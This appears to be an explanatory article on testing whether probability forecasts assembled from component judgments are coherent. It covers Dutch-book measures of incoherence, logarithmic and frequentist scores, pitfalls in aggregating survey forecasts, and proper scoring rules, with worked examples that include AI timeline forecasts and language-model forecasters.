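# Coherence checks on probabilistic forecasts built from component judgments

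## What does it mean for a forecast built from parts to be coherent?

A coherence check tests whether several probability judgments are consistent with one another under the laws of probability. Forecasters use it mostly on questions where past frequencies give little guidance, such as whether a new technology will arrive by a certain year. People tend to answer such a question by splitting it into parts, estimating each part and combining the estimates arithmetically. Anyone can then compare the result with the same person's direct estimate for the whole question, without waiting for the outcome.

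Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will do most office work by 2045 only if three things happen. Researchers must find a way for AI to learn a new job about as quickly as a person does (A), the cost of running such systems must fall below a human wage (B), and firms must adopt them on a large scale (C). She gives A a probability of 0.7, B a probability of 0.8 if A happens, and C a probability of 0.6 if A and B both happen. The probability of all three is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336. But when a colleague asks her directly how likely AI is to do most office work by 2045, she says 0.5, which contradicts her other three numbers.

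Probability here means a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), and it depends on what the believer knows. A conditional probability, such as P(B given A), is the probability of B assuming that A happens. It equals P(A and B) / P(A) if P(A) is above zero. The forecaster's 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 are component judgments, which are estimates of parts of a larger question. A component judgment can also be a cost or a growth rate. The 0.336 is her implied forecast, the answer calculated from the components. The 0.5 is her direct forecast, the answer she gives to the overall question itself.

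*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calls a set of forecasts coherent if it is consistent with some probability distribution, meaning some way of dividing a total of 1 among all possible outcomes. The forecaster's components already fix that division. She assigns 0.3 to A failing, 0.14 to A happening without B, 0.224 to A and B happening without C, and 0.336 to all three happening. These add up to 1, so the components are coherent among themselves. She can only raise the milestone to 0.5 by taking 0.164 from the other outcomes, which requires changing at least one component.

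She can't tell from the arithmetic which number is wrong. She could lower the direct forecast to 0.336, or she could decide that she had been too pessimistic about the steps and raise A to 0.8 and C to 0.78, which brings the product to almost exactly 0.5.

Whether her forecasts are coherent also depends on what she meant by "takes three steps". If all three steps are necessary but something else could still go wrong, the probability of the milestone is at most 0.336, so 0.5 is too high. If the three steps are only one of several sufficient routes, the probability is at least 0.336, and a direct forecast of 0.5 is coherent because the other 0.164 is her probability that AI reaches the milestone without all three steps. In what follows, we assume that the milestone happens exactly when A, B and C all do.

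### The basic rules

Four rules do most of the work.

| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | If rain tomorrow has probability 0.3, a dry day has 0.7. |
| Implication | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | Arrival by 2035 is also arrival by 2040, so the 2040 figure must be at least as high. |
| Chain rule | P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336 |
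| Total probability | P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not A) × P(not A) | An oil embargo has probability 0.3; an energy crisis has 0.6 with one and 0.1 without. The crisis then has 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25. |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use ten such conditions in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, adding, for example, a rule that two wordings of the same question must get the same probability. People break these rules even though they seem obvious.

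Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call one special case of the implication rule the conjunction rule: "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. They argue that people judging intuitively often break this rule, because a detailed story can seem more typical of the world than a bare one. *Conjunction Fallacy* describes a test they ran in July 1982 on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its scenario could not happen without the suspension.

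*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) gives the example of a hypothetical meteorologist who assigns a probability of 0.4 to rain on the first day, and 0.8 to rain on the second day if it rains on the first. He then assigns 0.2 to rain on both days. This is incoherent because, by the chain rule, his first two probabilities imply 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for rain on both days.

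The word "given" changes what coherence requires. Suppose the office-work forecaster had meant her 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 as unconditional probabilities, each step judged separately with no assumption about the others. The laws of probability would then require only that the chance of all three be between 0.1 (if the failures overlap as little as possible) and 0.6 (if they overlap as much as possible). Her direct estimate of 0.5 is within that range. Multiplying unconditional probabilities is correct only if the steps are independent, and steps toward a technology rarely are, since the same money and discoveries tend to advance several of them at once. A checker who multiplies numbers that the forecaster never meant as conditional will wrongly judge coherent forecasts to be incoherent.

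Total probability also gives a quick test, because the overall probability is a weighted average of the two conditional ones and must lie between them. Someone who puts the probability of an energy crisis at 0.6 with an embargo and 0.1 without one can coherently hold any overall figure from 0.1 to 0.6, depending on how likely they think an embargo is. An overall figure of 0.7 would be incoherent for any probability of an embargo.

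### Chains, trees and models

The simplest way to build a forecast is as a chain of steps, as in the running example. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, use a much longer chain to forecast whether AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They break the question into ten events, each conditional on the earlier ones. The first is that someone invents suitable algorithms (60%). The least likely is that running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker (16%), and the list ends with avoiding wars, pandemics and depressions that would derail progress. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

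Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities together is almost bound to give a low number. For the product to reach even 10%, the steps would have to average about 79% each. They say the result would be unfair if they had left out parallel routes or reverted to unconditional estimates, and they believe they avoided both errors. Some of their conditional estimates do differ from their unconditional ones. For example, in a world on the way to such AI, they expect chip factories to be built much faster than today and the risk of war to be higher.

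The essay is a useful case because its authors also had a direct forecast. They write that the product came out far below their own intuition, and that they chose to trust the product. The judges of the contest they were entering held direct forecasts between about 10% and 45%. The gap between those forecasts and the essay's 0.4% doesn't show that anyone was incoherent, because the coherence rules apply to one forecaster's numbers at a time.

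In a tree of conditions, the forecaster picks events that would change her mind about the final outcome and estimates that outcome both with and without each event. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three generalist forecasters with strong records to build trees for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They explain the method with a made-up medical example. Learning that someone has had a vaccine halves the chance of infection, and learning that this person has also been exposed to the virus then multiplies it by 3.5. The events in a tree need not cause the outcome or be necessary for it, so multiplying their probabilities together would be a mistake. A tree must instead obey the law of total probability, which limits how much an event can raise the forecast. If exposure multiplies a vaccinated person's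 risk by 3.5, the chance of exposure cannot exceed 1/3.5, or about 29%, because above that this one branch would contribute more than the person's total risk.

Forecasters who use trees can also become incoherent just by thinking further about a question. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025) describes a forecaster who first puts an outcome at 10%. The forecaster then estimates the chance of a related event, and of the outcome with and without it, and finds that these numbers imply 13%. Molly treats the shift as information, a sign that the related event was worth considering. That seems right for a first estimate that took a few seconds, but less so if the forecaster has already published the 10% and still defends it.

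The third way is a quantitative model fed with estimated inputs. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) turns estimates about computing power, research and AI skill into dates for milestones, and the project says that some of the inputs are intuitive guesses. One milestone is the "automated coder", an AI good enough to replace a company's entire coding staff. In a 2026 update, the project gave a simplified version with three inputs. One of its forecasters estimates that AI now makes software engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With a threshold of 32, the figure from the full model's median case, it takes about 25 months.

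Here the implied forecast is a date. To get probabilities, the project runs the full model many times with different input values and counts how often the milestone arrives by a given year. The forecast can depend heavily on one guess. According to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, which measures AI capabilities, a single uncertain input could move the automated-coder date in the AI Futures Model from 2028 to 2049.

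Incoherence is harder to show when a forecaster uses a model than when he multiplies three steps. With one forecaster's inputs, the model in the 2026 update gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. His own overall forecast is 60%, because he finds the model too confident. The two figures are compatible if he doubts the model's assumptions. For instance, he might think the model has an 80% chance of being sound, and that the milestone has only a 20% chance if it is not, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. This adjustment is legitimate, but a forecaster can use it to explain away almost any gap unless he says beforehand how far he trusts the model.

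### Coherence and correspondence

Coherence is separate from accuracy, which is how close forecasts come to what actually happens. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.5, like the forecaster's direct forecast for the office-work milestone, scores 0.25 whatever happens. Her implied forecast of 0.336 scores 0.113 if the milestone does not arrive by 2045 and 0.441 if it does. So she can know today that her two answers conflict without knowing which will score better.

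Calibration is a narrower property, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, so a single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Lindley and colleagues give the example of a meteorologist who states a 2/3 probability of rain on many days, when it rains on only half of them. He is miscalibrated, but his forecasts still have some use, because a listener who knows his record can read his 2/3 as 1/2.

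Psychologists contrast coherence with "correspondence", the agreement of a judgment with the facts. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, traces both words to philosophical theories of truth and credits the psychologist Kenneth Hammond with bringing them into research on judgment. Hammond thought the choice of standard explained much of the dispute over human rationality, because people often look irrational when researchers judge them by the rules of logic but quite capable when researchers score them against events. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, treat the two as the "gold standards" of the field.

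A forecaster can easily be coherent and still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, use the analogy of a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long and so gives the same wrong answer every time. Passing a few checks does not guarantee even coherence. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies the rules for complements and total probability. The same answers violate the chain rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 but the forecaster gives 0.5 for both events together.

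Coherence matters little for a forecast of tomorrow's weather, which can soon be checked against the outcome. A forecast about 2045 can't be given a Brier score until 2045, and judging the forecaster's calibration would take many such forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of predictions about human-level AI. Wright and colleagues conclude that ensuring coherence is the only strategy left when events lie in the far future and experts have had no feedback to learn from. Andrews and Sarkar measure coherence using the bets that would exploit a forecaster's inconsistent odds. Researchers can use questions that resolve sooner to test whether coherent forecasters also tend to be accurate.

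Coherence is a poor substitute for the outcome, even when it is the only thing one can check. Suppose well-informed estimates of the three steps would be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.12, but the forecaster's general optimism about AI has pushed hers to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, which multiply to about 0.34. The same optimism could easily lead her to a direct forecast of about one in three. That would almost exactly match the product of her estimates, but both figures would be nearly three times what the better estimates support.

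## How is incoherence measured?

Suppose two forecasters give the same component judgments, which imply a probability of 0.336. Asked for that probability directly, one answers 0.34 and the other answers 0.5. Both have violated the laws of probability, but the second has violated them by far more. A measure of incoherence expresses the size of each violation as a number.

Most measures start from betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets, at a forecaster's stated odds, that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple case. Someone believes a claim and its negation each to degree 0.51, so she will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true and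 51 cents for one worth $1 if it is false. She pays $1.02 in total and gets back $1 either way. The bets can be hypothetical, and the seller doesn't need to know anything about the claim.

*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that one half of the theorem can be proved using only expected values. If a forecaster's probabilities are coherent, some probability distribution matches all of them, and under that distribution every bet at her odds has an expected gain of zero. Bets that win in every possible outcome would have a positive expected gain, so no such bets exist at her odds.

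Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, consider the probabilities that tomorrow will be warm, that it will be rainy, and that it will be both. Each kind of weather corresponds to a point with coordinates of 0 or 1: (1, 1, 1) for a warm rainy day, (1, 0, 0) for a warm dry one, (0, 1, 0) for a cold rainy one, and (0, 0, 0) for a cold dry one. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these four points, which fill a tetrahedron. Any forecast outside the tetrahedron lies beyond at least one of its four faces, and each face corresponds to a bet.

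Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.7 to warm, 0.6 to rainy and 0.2 to both. One face of the tetrahedron represents the rule that P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(both) cannot exceed 1, but her numbers give 1.1. A bettor can therefore sell her $1 tickets on "warm" and "rainy" and buy one on "both", all priced at her probabilities, and collect a net $1.10. He will owe her at most $1 net whatever the weather, so he keeps at least 10 cents.

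### The largest guaranteed profit

The sure profit from a Dutch book can't measure incoherence on its own, because doubling every stake doubles the profit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. Andrews and Sarkar get a measure by limiting the bettor's total stake to one unit, where the stake is the amount a bet pays if the event happens.

The method starts with a list of events and identifies the atoms, which are the finest outcomes those events can distinguish. In the incidence matrix M, the entry Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 otherwise. A bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, pays bᵢpᵢ at the stated probability pᵢ, and receives bᵢ if the event happens. A negative stake means that the bettor sells the bet. If atom j occurs, the bettor's total gain is Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

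He then looks for the largest amount t that he can be sure of winning:

maximize t, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every atom j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The largest t is the arbitrage profit. It can't be negative, because the bettor can stake nothing. By de Finetti's theorem, it is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

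Andrews and Sarkar give an example in which a language model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in units of the stock's recent standard deviation. The model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of at most one unit, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one unit (or no change), and 0.8167 to either outcome. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, not 0.8167.

| Event | Stated probability | Atom: small fall | Atom: small rise | Atom: anything else | Stake |
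|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fall | 0.4000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1/3 |
| Small rise | 0.3833 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1/3 |
| Either | 0.8167 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |

The bettor buys a third of a unit of each part and sells a third of a unit of the whole. He pays 0.2611 and receives 0.2722. If the return is a small fall or a small rise, he collects a third on one part and owes a third on the whole. Otherwise, nobody owes anything. He keeps 0.01113 in every case, which is the gap of 0.0334 divided by three.

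Raising each part by the same 0.01113 and lowering the whole by 0.01113 makes the three numbers agree. Any other repair moves at least one of them further. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the arbitrage profit always equals the size of the smallest repair that makes the forecasts coherent, where a repair's size is its largest single adjustment.

To see why the profit can't be larger, suppose a coherent set of probabilities lies within 0.01 of every stated one. If the coherent set were correct, each unit of stake would gain at most 0.01 on average, and a bettor with one unit in total can't guarantee more than his average gain. To see why the profit can't be smaller, imagine an opponent who picks the true distribution. A bettor who knew the opponent's choice would put his whole unit on the most mispriced event, so the opponent would choose the distribution that makes the worst mispricing as small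 as possible. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about games of this kind, the bettor can secure just as much by choosing his stakes first. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short version of this proof and credits the result to earlier work, including a 2015 paper by De Bona and Finger.

The measured incoherence depends on how the bettor's stakes are capped. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, caps each stake separately, which makes the profit a weighted sum of adjustments. If the bettor could stake a full unit on each of the three stock events, the profit would be 0.0334, which equals the total adjustment needed. The choice of cap matters most for long lists of questions. A forecaster with twenty small, unrelated contradictions scores no worse on Andrews and Sarkar's measure than a forecaster with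 one of them, but she scores twenty times worse if each bet is capped separately and all events count equally.

Statisticians recognized this problem well before anyone applied such measures to AI. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) divide the sure loss by a reference amount, defined from the gambler's side, the bookmaker's side or a neutral one, and try several definitions to find a plausible range. In the encyclopedia's example, the two-cent loss is 1% of the $2 at stake but about 2% of the $1.02 that the buyer paid. A score of 0.01 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which bets the bettor could make.

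### Logarithmic and frequentist scores

Paleka and colleagues limit the bettor differently. They treat the forecaster as a dealer who changes her price as people trade with her. A bettor who moves her price for an event from F to p earns log p − log F if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − F) if it does not, using natural logarithms. Each further push in the same direction is worth less to him, so his guaranteed profit is finite even without a cap on stakes.

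For an event and its negation, the best guaranteed profit has an exact formula:

V = −2 log( √(F(P)(1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P))F(not P)) ).

With stated probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the bettor moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earns about 0.01 either way. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as inconsistent if this profit is 0.01 or more. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51 give a profit of only 0.0001. The profit is also a kind of distance. It equals the smallest value of a quantity that Hess and Levine study, the extra surprise someone should expect if they believe the stated numbers when a coherent set is true.

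Logarithms make the measure stricter near 0 and 1. The pair 0.5 and 0.6 and the pair 0.89 and 0.01 both have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, and Andrews and Sarkar's linear measure gives each pair 0.05. The logarithmic measure gives the second pair 0.057, more than five times the first pair's score. That seems right for forecasts of rare disasters, since the second forecaster has in effect put the same event at both 1% and 11%. Someone who will use the probabilities to set prices in cents might reasonably prefer the linear measure.

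Paleka and colleagues' other measure, which they call frequentist, asks whether a contradiction is larger than random error would produce. They imagine a forecaster who runs a perfect simulation of the world n times and reports how often each event occurs. Her answer for an event with true probability T would vary around T with a variance of T(1 − T)/n. For an event and its negation, the score is

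|F(P) + F(not P) − 1| / √( F(P)(1 − F(P)) + F(not P)(1 − F(not P)) + 0.001 ),

where the 0.001 only prevents division by zero. They set n at 400 and allow 2.58 standard deviations, which gives a limit of 0.129. The pair 0.5 and 0.59 scores 0.128 and just passes, while 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.143 and fails. The 400 is a decision about how strict to be. They did not estimate it from the noise of any real forecaster.

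### Bets on conditional forecasts

A forecast of B given A applies only if A happens, so it needs a different bet from the ones described so far. The usual solution is a called-off bet, in which the bet on B stands if A happens and everyone gets their money back if A fails. Paleka and colleagues do the same in their logarithmic market, where a conditional question scores zero when its condition fails.

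A bettor can use called-off bets against the office-work forecaster, who gave 0.7 to A, 0.8 to B given A, 0.6 to C given both, and 0.5 to all three. He sells her one unit of "all three" for 0.5, then buys the same bet in parts for less: 0.48 units of A, 0.6 units of B given A, and one unit of C given A and B. Each of the first two bets, if it wins, pays exactly enough to buy the next one.

| Outcome | Bet on A | Bet on B given A | Bet on C given A and B | Sale of "all three" | Total |
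|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | −0.336 | off | off | +0.5 | +0.164 |
| A without B | +0.144 | −0.48 | off | +0.5 | +0.164 |
| A and B without C | +0.144 | +0.12 | −0.6 | +0.5 | +0.164 |
| All three | +0.144 | +0.12 | +0.4 | −0.5 | +0.164 |

He wins 0.164 in every case, which equals the gap between her direct forecast and her implied one. His stakes add up to 3.08, so his profit per unit staked is about 0.053, the highest that any choice of stakes can achieve. The link between profit and adjustment still holds if each adjustment to a conditional probability is weighted by the probability of its condition.

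Paleka and colleagues' methods also apply to such chains. Under the logarithmic measure, her product of 0.336 and her direct forecast of 0.5 count as two answers to the same question.

| Stated probabilities | Profit per unit staked | Logarithmic score | Frequentist score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.51 for an event and its negation | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
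| 0.89 and 0.01 for an event and its negation | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.303 |
| The office-work forecast | 0.053 | 0.028 | 0.258 |

She fails both of Paleka and colleagues' tests clearly, with nearly three times the limit on one and twice the limit on the other.

### Rounding, noise and the choice of questions

Rounding forecasts can make coherent beliefs look incoherent. The arbitrage profit equals the largest adjustment needed to make the forecasts coherent, so rounding can't add more to it than the maximum rounding error in a single number. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005. The limit is 0.005 for answers in whole percentages and 0.025 for answers to the nearest five percentage points. If the office-work forecaster had rounded all four of her numbers to the nearest tenth, rounding could explain at most 0.05 of her 0.053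 profit.

Noise is harder to allow for. Paleka and colleagues argue that nobody should reject an election model for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. But an incoherence score can't go below zero, so noise doesn't cancel out as it would in an average. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, points out that a forecaster whose underlying probabilities are coherent will generally look incoherent if each stated probability comes from a small sample of her answers.

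To distinguish incoherence from noise, researchers can ask the same questions several times and compare the contradictions with the spread of the repeated answers. Kato cites an audit of a commercial AI model in which the sum of the probabilities of a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times the noise between repeated calls and too much for noise to explain. Repeating questions works less well with people, since they may remember their first answers.

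A score also depends heavily on the questions. A single question about an uncertain event can never reveal incoherence, and neither can any number of logically unrelated questions. The office-work forecaster would have scored zero if nobody had asked for her direct forecast. On Andrews and Sarkar's measure, adding questions can raise the score but never lower it, so comparing two forecasters is fair only if both answered the same questions.

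Researchers can rarely ask about everything. Each new event can double the number of atoms, so twenty events may produce about a million. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large set of events. Researchers therefore often test small groups of questions, which misses some contradictions. For example, a forecaster might give a probability of 0.5 to each of three companies winning a contract that only one can win. Any two of her answers are consistent because they add up to 1, but all three are incoherent because they add up to 1.5.

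### How little unconditional components say about the whole

The choice of questions matters most when the components are unconditional. Read that way, the office-work forecaster's 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 leave anything from 0.1 to 0.6 open for all three. Those limits follow from a general rule for n steps, in which the lower limit is 1 minus the summed chances of failure, or zero if that is negative:

max(0, sum of the probabilities − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ smallest probability.

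Every measure described above gives a score of zero to any direct forecast in that range. Forecasts of 0.15 and 0.55 for the milestone are both fully coherent with the same three components, even though they differ greatly.

The check is weaker still for longer chains. If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten happen can be anything from 0 to 0.9, although multiplying them as if they were independent gives 0.35. Knowing the joint probability of two steps helps only a little. If the office-work forecaster adds that A and B will both happen with probability 0.56, the range for all three shrinks to 0.16 to 0.56. If she also gives C a probability of 0.6 given A and B, the only coherent value is 0.336. A check on a chain can therefore detect very little unless the forecaster has given conditional probabilities.

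### Joining forecasts from different sources

Large forecasts often combine parts made by different people or programs. Kotawala shows that every contributor can be coherent while the combined forecast is not. In one example, four AI specialists were asked which sector would produce the largest US AI startup flotation of 2026. Each saw only one of the four possible answers (infrastructure, model labs, applications or other) and gave it a probability. Each specialist was coherent individually, but the four probabilities added up to 2.50 instead of 1. The nearest coherent forecast lowers each probability by about 0.375.

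Kotawala also proves that if each answer in the combined forecast comes from a single contributor, coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole only when no logical relation links one contributor's questions to another's. The four sectors don't meet that condition because exactly one of them must come true. In his experiments with language models, between 33% and 94% of the combined forecasts were incoherent, depending on the type of relation.

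In a chain of conditional steps, the probabilities of A, of B given A, and of C given both can take any values between 0 and 1 without contradicting one another. Three experts who each estimate one step will therefore always produce a coherent chain, even if they disagree completely about the world. Because a check of the chain alone can't fail, it has no value as evidence. A conflict can appear only when someone also gives a direct forecast or splits the question up in another way.

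### Medians and averages

Surveys usually publish a median or an average for each question, and these figures can be incoherent even if every respondent is coherent. Suppose three people divide their probability among three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. One gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), another (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the last (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Each person's numbers add up to 1, but the median for every outcome is 0.1, so the medians add up to 0.3. If the medians were used as prices for bets that pay 1, a bettor could buy a bet on every outcome for a total of 0.3 and be certain to collect 1.

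Medians do respect the implication rule. If A implies B, every coherent respondent gives A a probability no higher than B. When the answers to each question are sorted from lowest to highest, each answer for A is therefore no higher than the answer at the same position for B, including in the middle. So if the median for arrival by 2035 is higher than the median for arrival by 2040, at least one respondent contradicted themselves. This holds only if the same people answered both questions. With two separate groups, the medians could be in the wrong order just because one group was more optimistic.

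Averages are better at preserving rules about sums. The average of several coherent forecasts is also coherent as long as the events are unconditional, because averaging probability distributions gives another probability distribution. In the three-outcome example, each average is 1/3, so they add up to 1. Kotawala notes that the failure he describes therefore can't occur when every contributor answers every question and someone averages the results, but that takes many more answers.

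This fails for conditional forecasts, as Dragonevskiy notes. Suppose an optimist gives 0.9 to A and 0.9 to B given A, while a pessimist gives 0.1 to each. The optimist's probability for both events is 0.81 and the pessimist's is 0.01, which average to 0.41. But their average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25. Whenever people who are optimistic about one step also tend to be optimistic about the next, multiplying the group's averages gives a lower figure than averaging each person's product. The conditional probability that fits the group's averages for A and for both events is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, which is close to the optimist's figure because he thinks A is much more likely.

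Averages can also hide incoherence. In an example adapted from Kato, one person gives an event a probability of 0 and its negation 0.5, while another gives them 1 and 0.5. Both people are badly incoherent, but their average forecasts are 0.5 and 0.5, which are coherent. To find out whether survey respondents contradict themselves, a researcher has to compare each person's direct and implied forecasts before averaging.

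## What does coherence prove about accuracy?

Coherence has one proven link to accuracy. If a forecaster's probabilities for a set of events are incoherent, some coherent set of probabilities will score better than hers however the events turn out.

If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, one of her squared errors will be 0.16 and the other 0.36, for a total of 0.52, whether or not the event happens. Giving 0.5 to each would have made the total 0.50 in either case, so she could have known before the outcome that those probabilities would give a lower total.

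The result goes back to de Finetti. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that he had misgivings about his own betting argument, because a forecaster might adjust her stated odds based on what she expects her opponent to believe. He therefore replaced the opponent with a penalty equal to the squared error, and showed that both approaches rule out exactly the same forecasts.

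Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove the result for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by stating the probability she believes. Squared error is proper. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if she says 0.6 and 0.2425 if she says 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because saying 0.65 instead would cut her expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. Absolute error can also give incoherent forecasts the same penalty as coherent ones. Forecasts of 0.6 for both an event and its complement get a total penalty of 1 whatever happens, and so do forecasts of 0.5 for both.

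For squared error, the proof is geometric. The two probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a square. Coherent pairs add up to 1, so they lie on the diagonal from (1, 0), where the event happens, to (0, 1), where it doesn't. The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual outcome. The nearest coherent point to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the line between them meets the diagonal at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either corner is therefore the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that corner, which is 0.50, plus the squared distance between the two points, which is 0.02.

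With more events, the angle can be wider than a right angle, which makes the improvement larger. Predd and colleagues give an example with two events, one of which implies the other. It is as if a forecaster gave a technology a 0.95 probability of arriving by 2035 but only 0.55 of arriving by 2040. They show that 0.6 and 0.9 would do better in every case, and so would the nearest coherent pair, 0.75 and 0.75.

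| Outcome | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives by 2035 | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Arrives between 2035 and 2040 | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Does not arrive by 2040 | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Moving to the nearest coherent pair changes each number by 0.2, so it must reduce the total squared error by at least 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Hess and Levine state the general rule that the guaranteed improvement is at least the distance to the nearest coherent set of forecasts, using the distance measure that matches the scoring rule. For squared error, that measure is squared distance, so correcting a small contradiction guarantees very little improvement. Correcting 0.6 and 0.6 lowers the error by 0.02, but correcting 0.51 and 0.51 lowers it by only 0.0002. By comparison, raising a single forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the error by 0.09 if the event happens and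 raises it by 0.11 if it doesn't.

### Forecasts with conditions

Predd and colleagues' theorem covers only unconditional forecasts, while most forecasts built from steps use conditional ones. Schervish and colleagues extend it by scoring a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs. The office-work forecaster, who gave 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 for the three steps and 0.5 for the milestone, can therefore also find a coherent set that scores better than hers whatever happens. She can find it from the called-off bets that won money from her, by raising the probabilities the bettor bought and lowering the one he sold, roughly in proportion to his stakes. This gives about 0.74, 0.85 and 0.67 for the steps, and their product, 0.421, for the milestone.

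| Outcome | Total squared error, original | Total squared error, revised |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 0.740 | 0.725 |
| A without B | 0.980 | 0.967 |
| A and B without C | 0.740 | 0.716 |
| All three | 0.540 | 0.534 |

The revised set wins in every row, but never by more than 0.024.

Coherence has to be defined more carefully when every forecast is conditional. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2011), in *Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules*, give the example of someone who assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, under the same condition, to two results that can't both happen. These probabilities are inconsistent, but if the condition fails, the bets are cancelled and nobody loses anything. Schervish and colleagues call forecasts incoherent only if they lead to a loss in every possible outcome, so by their definition the pair is coherent. Gilio and Sanfilippo ignore outcomes in which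 no condition is met, which makes the pair incoherent. They prove that a set of conditional forecasts is coherent in this stricter sense exactly when no other set scores at least as well in every outcome. Their proof covers continuous, bounded proper scores such as squared error.

The two definitions rarely give different results for a complete chain or tree. If the forecaster also gives the condition a probability above zero, a bettor can add a small bet against the condition to make money when it fails too.

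### What the improvement doesn't cover

The guarantee applies only to the total score for all the questions, so the score on the milestone alone can get worse. If AI does do most office work by 2045, the squared error will be 0.25 for the forecaster's original 0.5 and 0.335 for the revised 0.421. Her total score still improves because the combined squared error of her component judgments falls by more than the milestone's rises.

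The theorem also doesn't justify the common practice of replacing a direct forecast with the product of the step probabilities. If she keeps her components and lowers the milestone forecast to 0.336, her total error when all three steps happen rises from 0.54 to 0.73. If she keeps the milestone forecast at 0.5 and raises A to 0.8 and C to 0.78, her total error when A fails rises from 0.74 to 0.89. Either change could still be right if she has reason to trust some of her numbers more than others.

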